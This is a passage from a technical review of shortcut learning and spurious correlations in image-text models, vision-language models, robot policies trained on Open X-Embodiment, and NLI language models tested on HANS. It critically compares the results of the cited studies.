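Sarridis and colleagues put more weight on the quality of the data. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated set, averaged 78.7% on the worst group of UrbanCars. Those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which they describe as unfiltered, averaged 54.1%. They attribute the gap of about 25 points to curation alone, but their other averages, in percent, make this doubtful:

| Training data | ImageNet | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
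|---|---|---|---|
| DFNDR-2B (curated) | 78.4 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| DFN-2B (curated) | 79.9 | 73.3 | 62.8 |
| LAION-2B (loosely filtered) | 71.8 | 76.0 | 62.2 |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B (described as unfiltered) | 75.0 | 77.7 | 54.1 |
| MetaCLIP2-2.5B (curated) | 77.4 | 84.2 | 49.7 |
| DataComp-1B (curated) | 77.3 | 81.1 | 62.0 |
| CommonPool-1B (unfiltered) | 54.0 | 52.7 | 62.0 |

DFN-2B is also curated, but on UrbanCars it scored about the same as LAION-2B, and MetaCLIP2-2.5B scored below CommonCrawl-2.5B. DFNDR-2B also differs in more than filtering, because its makers added information from other models to the image-text pairs. CommonCrawl-2.5B may not be an unfiltered baseline, because its models do far better on ImageNet than those trained on CommonPool-1B, and Meta trained some of its first MetaCLIP models on a curated set of the same size from the same web crawl.

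DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B are a closer match, because DataComp-1B was filtered from the same kind of web pool. The curated set is 28 points ahead on CelebA, but the two are level on UrbanCars. Each average covers a different mixture of models, so this comparison isn't fully controlled either. Curation often helps, but usually by less than the 25-point gain in the study's most favorable comparison.

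### Why the two studies seem to disagree

On CounterAnimal, larger models helped and more data did little. Among the 194 models, data size predicted robustness and model size did not. The benchmarks explain part of the conflict. CounterAnimal changes only the background, while UrbanCars can also add a misleading object. Sarridis and colleagues calculated the correlations separately for different kinds of UrbanCars picture:

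| What conflicts with the type of car | Correlation with model size | Correlation with data size |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Background only | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Second object only | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Larger models did better in this study when only the background was misleading, as they did on CounterAnimal. Their advantage mostly disappeared when the second object was misleading. Perhaps larger models are better at noticing everything in a picture, including objects irrelevant to the answer.

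The two studies disagree about data largely because they cover different ranges of dataset size. Wang and colleagues compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B, which is five times as large. The correlation of 0.41 covers training sets that differ almost a thousandfold in size, including some too small to produce a useful model. Models trained on 13 million pairs from CommonPool, for example, averaged 3.8% on ImageNet and 21.2% on the worst group of UrbanCars. Including such models strengthens the correlation. Between LAION-400M and LAION-2B, the average in Sarridis and colleagues' study rose only from 60.3% to 62.2% on UrbanCars and fell from 79.0% to 76.0% on CelebA. Where the two studies overlap, they therefore agree that adding several times more data of the same kind does little once a web collection has hundreds of millions of pairs.

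Worst-group accuracy also measures something different from the drop in accuracy. A weak model can have a small drop because it does badly everywhere. MiniGPT-4, an early model that answers questions about images, dropped by 8.3 points on CounterAnimal, but it recognized only 48% of the easy animals when choosing among 20 names. Such a model would score poorly on worst-group accuracy, which reflects general skill as well as resistance to spurious features.

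### Models that answer questions

Newer vision-language models answer questions in words and can reason about a picture first. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 of them on 124 kinds of spurious correlation. One picture shows a person walking with ski poles, and the poles can lead models to answer that the person is skiing.

To find such cases, the researchers gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and collected its 11,225 mistakes. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out 194 mistakes that a spurious feature seemed to have caused. For each one, the researchers generated ten pictures with the feature and ten without it. They kept the case if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. The benchmark, SpuriVerse, contains the original picture for each case and the ten generated pictures with the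 spurious feature.

No model scored above 37.9% on the original pictures, where guessing would score 40.7%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, accuracy ranged from 64% to 85%. GPT-4o's 15.3% on the original pictures is a poor measure of its ability, because the benchmark includes only those it got wrong. The generated pictures are somewhat fairer to it. On those, OpenAI's reasoning models o4-mini and o3 did best, with 51.5% and 50.0%. Neither was used to select the cases, so the weakness isn't specific to the models that were, although related models may share it.

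Yang and colleagues also told the models to describe any potentially misleading features and then answer without relying on them. With this instruction, GPT-4o's accuracy on the original pictures rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by only about 2 points. GPT-4o could therefore find the right answer for some of the pictures but didn't do so by default.

### Training on some correlations and testing on others

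Yang and colleagues next fine-tuned two models on some of the 124 correlations and tested them on others. Accuracies are in percent:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, unseen correlations | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary questions | Llama-3.2-11B, unseen correlations | Llama-3.2-11B, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 81.2 | 41.6 | 73.4 |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4 | 79.8 | 48.8 | 71.2 |
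| Original misleading pictures | 45.6 | 81.4 | 59.2 | 66.5 |
| Generated misleading pictures | 78.4 | 67.2 | 80.0 | 56.8 |
| Generated misleading pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8 | 74.5 | 71.2 | 64.7 |

Training on the generated pictures roughly doubled the models' accuracy on correlations they had not trained on. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of using the whole scene instead of relying on the most obvious feature. If so, variety changed the kinds of rules the models tended to use, even for features missing from the fine-tuning data.

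In every training picture, the most striking feature suggests the wrong answer, so a model could instead learn to reject whatever answer that feature suggests. This rule would also work on unseen correlations, but it would fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Accuracy on ordinary questions did fall, by 14 points for Qwen and 17 for Llama. Adding ordinary questions to the training data, which penalizes automatic rejection, roughly halved these losses but also reduced the gains.

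Yang and colleagues instead attribute the losses to models no longer using shortcuts, which normally provide part of their accuracy. Both explanations may be partly right. Testing the fine-tuned models on the matching pictures without the misleading feature would help distinguish them. A model that uses the whole scene should do well on those pictures, while one that rejects the obvious answer should do badly.

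### Models of 2026

Some more recent models still have trouble with backgrounds. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) asks models whether an object is in a picture. The pictures form four groups, depending on whether the object is present and whether its usual surroundings are. Accuracies are in percent:

| Model | All pictures | Worst group | Worst group after targeted training |
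|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 54.4 | 32.0 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.7 | 46.3 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.8 | 47.5 | 59.2 |

The two Qwen models did better than the older LLaVA, but in the worst group they still scored below the 50% expected from guessing yes or no. They are small open models, so we can't infer much from their scores about the leading models of 2026.

The targeted training uses combinations that ordinary data usually lacks. It teaches the model to answer "yes" when the object appears without its usual surroundings and "no" when the surroundings appear without the object. These examples rule out answering from the surroundings alone, as a picture of a cow on sand does. The test pictures were new but came from the same constructed collection, so the gains in the table don't show that the models can handle other kinds of spurious features.

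MM-SpuBench, a separate benchmark, gives some evidence of wider improvement. Accuracy rose from 73.8% to 88.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, but only from 60.1% to 64.3% for Qwen3.5-9B. The benchmark's questions are about which feature best identifies an object, and Yang and colleagues point out that a model's answer may not match the feature it actually uses.

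## Robot policies trained on many separately collected datasets

A robot can also do the wrong task because of its surroundings. A robot policy is a model that turns camera images, and usually a written instruction, into movements. Many current policies start from a pretrained image-text model and then learn from demonstrations, in which a person steers a robot through a task. Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a widely used open collection, combines more than 60 datasets from different laboratories. It contains over a million episodes, each a recording of one demonstration.

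In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a simulator to test three policies trained on OXE. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently went to pick up a coke can instead. They had trained on both tasks, but the spoon task comes from one sub-dataset, Bridge, and the coke task only from another, RT-1. Xing and colleagues attribute the mistake to visual cues such as the background and camera viewpoint, but did not identify which cue the policies followed.

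### How the scene comes to stand in for the instruction

Laboratories often record one task many times in one fixed setting. If every scene with a cabinet comes with the instruction "open the cabinet", a policy can predict the demonstrated movements from the picture alone. *APT* (2026) shows that if the picture leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about the instruction, the best policy that ignores the instruction has a training loss at most ε higher than the best policy that uses it. When ε is zero, the two policies have the same training loss, so training does not favor using the instruction.

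To see how often this happens, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained policies without any instructions. Success rates, in percent, were:

| Simulated test | Trained without instructions | Trained with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 44.6 | 47.8 |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2 | 97.8 |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0 | 92.0 |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8 | 97.4 |

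In LIBERO's Spatial, Object and Long tests, each scene has only one task, so a high score doesn't show that a policy follows instructions. In LIBERO Goal, the same scene can have different tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove, and the policy that isn't given instructions fails.

Lian and colleagues also trained on Bridge and RT-1 together. The policy without instructions reached a loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the policy with instructions. That is about 60% higher, so the instructions carried useful information in this more varied data, although Lian and colleagues call the two losses comparable.

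OXE's sub-datasets overlap little. Xing and colleagues counted 182,158 tasks, of which only 165 appear in more than one sub-dataset. Most sub-datasets have fewer than ten tasks. Images from different sub-datasets also form separate clusters, whereas those from common image datasets intermingle.

### Two datasets with nothing in common

Xing and colleagues model a collection of robot datasets as a mixture of sub-datasets. Let *u* be a factor that should determine the robot's movements, such as the task, and *v* a factor that should not, such as the camera viewpoint. Suppose there are two sub-datasets of equal size, *u* and *v* are independent within each, and no task or viewpoint appears in both.

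The entropy *H*(*u*) is the average uncertainty about *u* in bits. For *n* equally likely values, it is log₂ *n*. The mutual information *I*(*u*, *v*) is the number of bits by which knowing *v* reduces the uncertainty about *u*. Xing and colleagues measure the strength of the shortcut by a normalized version,

*Ī*(*u*, *v*) = 2*I*(*u*, *v*) / [*H*(*u*) + *H*(*v*)]

which is 0 when the factors are independent and 1 when each determines the other.

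Write *u*₁ and *v*₁ for the factors within the first sub-dataset, and *u*₂ and *v*₂ for those within the second. Identifying a task takes one bit to settle which sub-dataset it belongs to, plus the average uncertainty that remains within a sub-dataset. The same goes for viewpoints, so

*H*(*u*) = 1 + [*H*(*u*₁) + *H*(*u*₂)]/2

*H*(*v*) = 1 + [*H*(*v*₁) + *H*(*v*₂)]/2

The viewpoint reveals which sub-dataset an episode came from. It reveals nothing more about the task, because the two factors are independent within a sub-dataset. Knowing *v* therefore removes exactly one bit of uncertainty about *u*, and *I*(*u*, *v*) = 1. If *C* is the sum of the four entropies within the sub-datasets, then

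*Ī*(*u*, *v*) = 2 / (2 + *C*/2) = 4 / (*C* + 4)

If each sub-dataset has one task and one viewpoint, *C* = 0 and the result is 1, so the viewpoint determines the task. If each has four equally likely tasks and four equally likely viewpoints, every entropy is 2 bits, *C* = 8, and the result is 1/3.

This drop from 1 to 1/3 makes variety look more effective than it is, because the unnormalized information is one bit in both cases and only the denominator has grown. In the varied data, the viewpoint still narrows eight tasks down to four. Variety dilutes the shortcut, since a policy that uses only the viewpoint must now guess among those four tasks, so it has to use the instruction as well. But the data contains only 32 of the 64 combinations of task and viewpoint, however many episodes the two laboratories record. A policy can therefore fit the data by following the instruction but choosing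 only among tasks recorded from the current viewpoint, much like the shortcut CLIP learned when only some classes appeared as sketches. Contradicting that rule would require episodes that show one laboratory's tasks from the other's viewpoints.

The same derivation with *m* equally large, disjoint sub-datasets gives log₂ *m* bits. Xing and colleagues analysed a selection of 27 sub-datasets from OXE, for which this would be about 4.8 bits. Pooling more separately collected datasets can therefore strengthen the shortcut by making the scene a better guide to the task.

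Xing and colleagues also derive an upper limit on *Ī* that falls to zero as the overlap becomes complete. This limit fails if the sub-datasets use the shared values in different proportions. Suppose two laboratories share two tasks and two cameras, but one uses task A 90% of the time and camera A 90% of the time, while the other favors task B and camera B equally strongly. The overlap is complete, yet the viewpoint still carries 0.32 bits of information about the task. Because of the overlap, however, 18% of the episodes now pair task A with camera B or task B with camera A. The shortcut is now only a correlation, like that between cows and grass, and enough data can correct it.

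The model doesn't explain why a policy would follow the scene when it could follow the instruction. Xing and colleagues suggest that OXE's sub-datasets differ more in their images than in their instructions. They show that in a linear model, moving the two sets of viewpoints *t* times as far apart makes the weight on the viewpoint grow about *t* times as fast at the start of training.

### Controlled tests in simulation

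To test this account, Xing and colleagues used ten LIBERO tasks in which a robot arm moves a bowl onto a red plate. The tasks differ in the bowl's starting position, which the instruction specifies, and each had 200 demonstrations. One sub-dataset paired some starting positions with one range of camera angles, and the other paired different positions with a different range. The researchers then swapped the pairings at test time, so a policy that relied on the camera angle would reach for the wrong place.

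They trained three policies: a small one that takes no instructions, a vision-language-action model called MiniVLA, and π0, a larger model that the robotics company Physical Intelligence had pretrained on extensive robot data. When the camera ranges were narrow and far apart, all three policies relied completely on the shortcut and never succeeded. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together reduced this reliance and eventually led to some successes. Adding more starting positions to each sub-dataset helped only the two policies that take instructions.

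The test of wider ranges doesn't cleanly separate the effect of variety from the effect of overlap. Xing and colleagues kept the centres of the two ranges fixed, so widening the ranges also brought their edges closer to each other and to the test angles.

More variety can also do harm. In another experiment, MiniVLA's success on swapped pairings fell to zero when the number of viewpoints rose from two to ten, one for each task. Mutual information explains the drop. When two viewpoints cover five tasks each, the viewpoint carries 1 bit of information about the task and *Ī* is about 0.46. With ten viewpoints, it carries 3.3 bits and *Ī* is 1.

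### A third object seen from both cameras

Xing and colleagues then fine-tuned π0 on a real robot arm. Both a tissue bag and a snack bag lay on the table in every episode. Demonstrations with the tissue bag used only the left camera, and those with the snack bag used only the right. In the test, they swapped the cameras. People watched each trial and gave 1 for clearly following the shortcut, 0.5 for unclear behaviour and 0 for trying to follow the instruction. The averages were:

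| Fine-tuning data | Shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two bags, one camera each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Plus a third object, filmed from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| Plus generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Pretraining on a large robot collection did not stop π0 from learning a shortcut from a small fine-tuning set. Adding a third object to that set removed the shortcut, even though the new data still never showed the snack bag from the left camera or the tissue bag from the right. A policy could still have fitted every demonstration by using the camera view to choose between the two bags and using the instruction only for the third object. So the extra data changed which rule π0 learned without ruling out reliance on the camera. The information measure *I* does not predict so large an effect, since it falls only from 1 bit to 0.5 if the third object makes up half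 of each camera's episodes.

It isn't clear that overlap was responsible. The third object also gave each camera two tasks, so π0 could no longer ignore the instruction. Adding a different new object for each camera would also have given each camera two tasks, but without any overlap. Xing and colleagues did not try this.

The generated views supply the missing combinations because an image model redraws each picture as the other camera would see it. They helped somewhat less than the third object, perhaps because such images contain errors, but with only ten trials per condition the difference may be due to chance.

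### Editing existing data

When new demonstrations are too expensive to collect, researchers can edit existing ones to break the link between object and scene. Xing and colleagues cut the target object out of each picture, filled in the background, and pasted in an object from the other sub-dataset. They tested this on a robot that had moved a banana only on a yellow tablecloth, seen from the left, and a watermelon only on a bare table, seen from the right. Their shortcut score is based on whether the robot went for the right object, not whether it finished the task. The edits lowered π0's score from 0.8 to 0.25. In simulated versions of the Bridge and RT-1 settings, the score fell only from 1.0 to 0.68.

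These fine-tuning sets had only 20 demonstrations per real sub-dataset. *OXE-AugE* (Ji, Polavaram and colleagues, 2025) applied a related method to much of OXE, where four types of robot account for over 85% of the real episodes. It replaced the robot in each video with up to nine others while keeping the scene and task the same, which produced over 4.4 million episodes. Fine-tuning on these raised the success of π0 and another policy by 24–45% on arm and gripper combinations absent from the training data. Because these combinations were new, the edits must have done more than add examples of the test conditions.

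However, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* that carelessly mixing real and synthetic data can corrupt what a policy learns. *RoboCasa365* (2026) reports that pretraining on human demonstrations of 300 tasks worked better than pretraining on the same demonstrations plus automatically generated ones for 60 tasks.

### Larger and more varied robot data

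Most studies from 2026 agree that variety in the training data matters, but the kind of variety matters too. In RoboCasa365, pretraining on 300 tasks instead of 50 helped most on unfamiliar tasks with several steps. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), policies trained on eight tasks did 6.6 points better in new scenes if those tasks had varied the scene, and 9.4 points better with new objects if they had varied the object. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) pretrained policies on 100 to 5,000 hours of first-person video, and performance rose faster with hours when the added video also included new tasks and scenes.

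The closest support for the role of overlap comes from Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026), in *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer*. They adapted π0.5, a successor to π0, to a new robot using 50 demonstrations on that robot plus data from others. More varied cameras and backgrounds raised success by 17% on average, but more varied grippers and arms raised it only from 42% to 44%. Transfer across grippers and arms improved when the data included pairs, in which two robots do the same task with the same objects in the same layout. On real robots, data with such pairs raised success by an average of 22.5% over large unpaired datasets. However, a robot's body is not a spurious feature, because different grippers need different movements. Besides contradicting a shortcut, the pairs also show how one robot's movements correspond to another's.

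Separate datasets don't always create a shortcut. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) summarizes experiments by Lin and colleagues in which training in 32 environments, each with its own single object and 50 demonstrations, was enough for about 90% success with new objects in new environments. Object and environment were perfectly linked (*Ī* = 1), but the robot had to do the same task everywhere, so the environment offered no shortcut for choosing a task. Fragmentation is harmful when the scene predicts something that should change the robot's movements.

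Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* that varied pretraining can also help a policy connect datasets that look very different. They fine-tuned policies on videos of people and robot demonstrations. The robot demonstrations showed eggs going into cartons, but only the human videos showed eggs being sorted by colour. With little or no robot pretraining, policies gained nothing from the human videos. After pretraining on many scenes, tasks and robots, adding the videos raised sorting accuracy from 57% to 78%. The model's encodings of human and robot data also overlapped more, although no one had paired the two kinds of data. Variety seems to have favoured features that apply to both hands and grippers, but without the human videos, more varied pretraining never taught the robot to sort.

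Later policies still respond to familiar scenes instead of instructions. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) tested π0.5 and a smaller model, SmolVLA, on picking one of several objects, including objects in places where they had not appeared in training. In the harder tests, the policies remained much better at picking up any object than at picking up the requested one, even as the training data grew. In *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a policy trained on two tasks, each with a matching visual cue, followed the cue when it conflicted with the instruction. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) reports that some policies still carry out the familiar task when the instruction is changed or removed.

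## Language models on text that breaks the shortcuts in their training sets

Language models can respond to a familiar pattern in a text instead of its meaning. The best-known case comes from natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis, each a sentence, and decides how they relate. The correct answer is "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. MNLI, a widely used training set, has about 393,000 such pairs. The premises come from many kinds of speech and writing, and crowd workers wrote the hypotheses.

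Two pairs from McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, show how a model can get the right answer for a bad reason:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct answer | Answer from word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | Entailment | Entailment |
| The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. | Not entailment | Entailment |

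The word-overlap shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Here the hypothesis uses "the", "actor", "paid" and "judge", and both premises contain all four. The correct answer depends on who paid whom, but the two premises differ only in word order, so any rule that ignores word order gives both pairs the same answer and gets one of them wrong.

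Training on MNLI does little to discourage the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support it and 261 that contradict it, so it is right about 89% of the time when it applies. In 133 of the 261 contradicting pairs, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis drops, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can fit these 133 pairs by adding an exception for dropped negations and keeping the shortcut for everything else.

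### HANS

McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs generated from 30 templates, to find out which rule models had learned. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in half of the pairs, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. They used verbs that are common in MNLI and nouns that make sense in either role, so unfamiliar words or absurd sentences can't easily explain a failure.

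"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, which Google had pretrained on books and Wikipedia. All four did well on ordinary MNLI pairs and on the half of HANS where the shortcut works. On the half where it fails, their accuracy was mostly below 10%. Guessing would have scored near 50%, so the models were consistently applying the wrong rule. Linguists got 97% of a sample right. Online workers got 76%, but they did equally well on both halves, so their mistakes probably had other causes.

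BERT seems to have had the knowledge it needed. Earlier tests had shown that it could tell subjects from objects, yet it misjudged every pair of sentences that differed only in swapping the two, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". McCoy and colleagues concluded that training on MNLI had not taught BERT how to use this knowledge for inference.

Adding 30,000 pairs in the style of HANS to the training data mostly fixed the problem without lowering BERT's accuracy on MNLI. But when the researchers left some templates out of the added data, the results were mixed. BERT scored 0% on passive premises that entail the hypothesis, like the first pair in the table. The added data still contained many passives that were not entailments, so BERT had probably replaced its old shortcut with a new one, that a passive premise never entails anything. The extra sketches had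 a similar effect on CLIP.

### Text from new sources

Pretraining looked much better in other tests from the same period. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) used seven datasets: four of reviews, and one each for NLI, reading comprehension and judging how similar two sentences are. They trained each model on text from one source and tested it on text from another. The 13 models ranged from simple word counts to RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pretrained on about ten times as much text. The table compares pretrained models with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one word at a time. The first two rows give correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100, and the others give accuracy in percent.

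| Training source → test source | LSTM | BERT Base | BERT Large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity: image captions → video captions | 75.7 → 38.3 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 92.8 → 90.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| Similarity: headlines → other news sentences | 66.2 → −1.9 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 88.3 → 63.6 | 91.3 → 75.5 |
| Film reviews: short, expert → long, amateur | 87.5 → 78.0 | 91.9 → 87.5 | 93.6 → 88.3 | 95.6 → 92.8 |
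| Film reviews: long, amateur → short, expert | 89.9 → 63.7 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |

The pretrained models' performance dropped far less than the LSTM's. Making BERT larger did not reduce its drop, but RoBERTa's drop was usually smaller than that of either version of BERT. Hendrycks and colleagues took this as evidence that more diverse pretraining data helps. But this is a single comparison, and RoBERTa's data was larger as well as more varied.

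The quantity of text can't be the whole explanation either. Some of the fragile older models used GloVe, a set of word encodings derived from roughly 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas BERT's pretraining text had about 3 billion. GloVe gives each word a fixed encoding, while BERT learns to process whole passages, so what a model learns from its text seems to matter as well.

These tests also can't show whether a model relies on word overlap. BERT Base trained on MNLI's telephone conversations scored 81.4% on new conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face speech, but the same kind of model failed on HANS. Crowd workers wrote MNLI's hypotheses in much the same way for every genre, so the shortcut probably works about as well for letters as for telephone calls.

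### What a few hundred counterexamples did

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, returned to HANS with larger models and longer fine-tuning. Accuracies are in percent:

| Model | Pretraining text | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base, not pretrained | None | 67.9 | 49.9 |
| BERT Base | 16 GB | 84.5 | 62.5 |
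| BERT Large | 16 GB | 86.2 | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa Base | 160 GB | 87.4 | 74.1 |
| RoBERTa Large | 160 GB | 89.1 | 77.1 |

More pretraining text and larger networks both helped here. But assuming RoBERTa Large classified every entailed pair correctly, it classified only about 54% of the non-entailed pairs correctly.

Tu and colleagues traced the gains to exceptions in MNLI. They found 727 pairs that are not entailments even though every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, presumably by a stricter criterion, but both counts are less than 0.2% of the training set. Tu and colleagues then ranked all the non-entailed pairs by word overlap and removed progressively more, starting with the highest. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models scored close to 50% on HANS, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the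 same number of random pairs did not hurt performance.

This experiment is the text equivalent of removing photos of cows on sand from the training data. BERT and RoBERTa had been pretrained on huge amounts of text in which word order changes the meaning of a sentence, but they still did not prefer the intended rule when MNLI contained little evidence against the shortcut. Tu and colleagues concluded that pretraining helps models learn more from rare exceptions in the fine-tuning data but does not let them extrapolate to patterns missing from it.

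If that is right, a pretrained model needs less data to correct a shortcut that has exceptions in the training set. Under strict underdetermination, the shortcut holds for every training example, so the model has no exceptions to learn from and this benefit disappears.

The removal experiment only approximates strict underdetermination, because the remaining data may still have contained slight evidence against the shortcut. The 6.4% amounts to about 25,000 pairs, most of them with partial overlap. RoBERTa Large held up a little better than the other models, so much larger models might behave differently.

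A second experiment removed far fewer examples. The task was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. In the training set, questions that use the same words usually have the same meaning. In the test set, PAWS, swapping words changes the meaning, as when "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" becomes a question about whether all dogs are dumb. Pretraining alone did not help BERT Base on PAWS, where it scored 36.1% with pretraining and 40.6% without.

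Training BERT on NLI data alongside the Quora pairs raised its score to 45.9%. When Tu and colleagues then removed 228 counterexamples from the 364,000 Quora pairs, the score fell to 38.2%, whereas removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. Removing the counterexamples from the NLI data made little difference. The added variety therefore worked mainly by helping BERT learn from the 228 Quora counterexamples.

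Models also take longer to learn the exceptions. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Developers who stop training when accuracy on ordinary examples stops improving may leave the shortcut in place.

### One hundred versions of BERT

When the data contains so few counterexamples, chance can affect which rule a model learns. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI pairs. The table gives their accuracy, in percent, on five kinds of HANS pair where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

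| Premise | Wrongly inferred hypothesis | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0 | 19 | 66 |
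| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0 | 1 | 4 |

These differences did not appear in results on familiar data, as with the ten diffusion models trained on the same arrows. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training could end at many points that fit MNLI about equally well, and that which one a model reaches depends on small accidents. As remedies, they propose models with a stronger inductive bias or training data that covers more sentence structures.

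BERT's pretraining data was the same in every run, so any bias it gave the model toward one rule was too weak to determine which rule each run learned. The runs did agree on passives, such as the sentence about the actor and the judge, but they followed the wrong rule. However, these models made only three passes through MNLI, and Tu and colleagues' results suggest that longer training would have raised some of the scores.

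### Failures that have gone

Large language models handle these sentences much better. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models with up to 405 billion parameters, putting a few solved examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on MNLI. The models did badly on HANS without examples, but with several, the largest scored well above 70%, so they must have rejected at least 40% of the hypotheses that word overlap wrongly supports. Earlier models had mostly rejected fewer than 10%.

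Memorized test questions are unlikely to explain good scores on HANS. Madaan and colleagues trained two models from scratch and found almost no HANS text in the pretraining data. The models had 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and trained on the same 2 trillion tokens. The smaller one never beat guessing on HANS, while the larger one did much better on most of the NLI tests. Varied text was therefore not enough by itself, and the model also needed to be large or, possibly, to train for longer.

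*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested eight language models on pairs of premises and hypotheses that none of them could have trained on. The premises came from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, and volunteers checked the labels. For 148 pairs, the instructions for writing the hypotheses ruled out the best-known giveaways, such as a "not" in every contradiction. All eight models labelled between 93% and 98% of these pairs correctly.

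Two failures of older models are mostly absent from large language models. The newer models no longer treat word overlap as near-certain proof of entailment, and they can draw ordinary inferences without words that give away the answer. Researchers haven't isolated the cause. The newer models are larger, were trained on far more text, and answer from a prompt instead of being fine-tuned on MNLI.

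Repeating the 2019 procedure still produces the 2019 result. In *UNMASK* (2026), an ordinary BERT fine-tuned on MNLI scored 84.6% on that dataset but only 9.5% on the HANS pairs where general word overlap suggests the wrong answer. A method that searches for shortcuts and trains the model to avoid them raised the score on those pairs to 54.3%, though results varied widely between runs.

Word overlap may still influence larger models, though less strongly. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that these models tended to be less accurate on datasets with less overlap, but those datasets also had longer sentences. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) reports that giving models a few examples was not enough to prevent shortcuts, and suggests that step-by-step reasoning might help.

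### Cues that current models can still use

The giveaways that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed come from how people wrote MNLI. Negation is much more common in hypotheses labeled as contradictions than in the others. A simple classifier given only the hypothesis gets 54.3% right, compared with 33% for guessing.

To see whether current models use such cues, the researchers deleted all the nouns. Take the premise "The committee approved the budget" and the hypothesis "The committee did not approve the budget". Without nouns, they become "The approved the" and "The did not approve the". Nobody can tell what the sentences are about, but "not" still suggests a contradiction. Keeping only the nouns and verbs does the opposite, because it removes "not" and leaves the subject matter. The researchers measured how much of a model's ability survives by

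*R* = 100 × (*s*′ − *c*) / (*s* − *c*)

where *s* is accuracy on the intact text, *s*′ is accuracy on the altered text, and *c* is the accuracy expected from guessing. For example, a RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI scores 87.8% and has an *R* of 72 without nouns. Since guessing gives 33.3%, it still gets about 73% of the pairs right.

On the new pairs, *R* for some of the models was:

| Model | No nouns, MNLI style | No nouns, without cues | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, without cues |
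|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | not tested | not tested |

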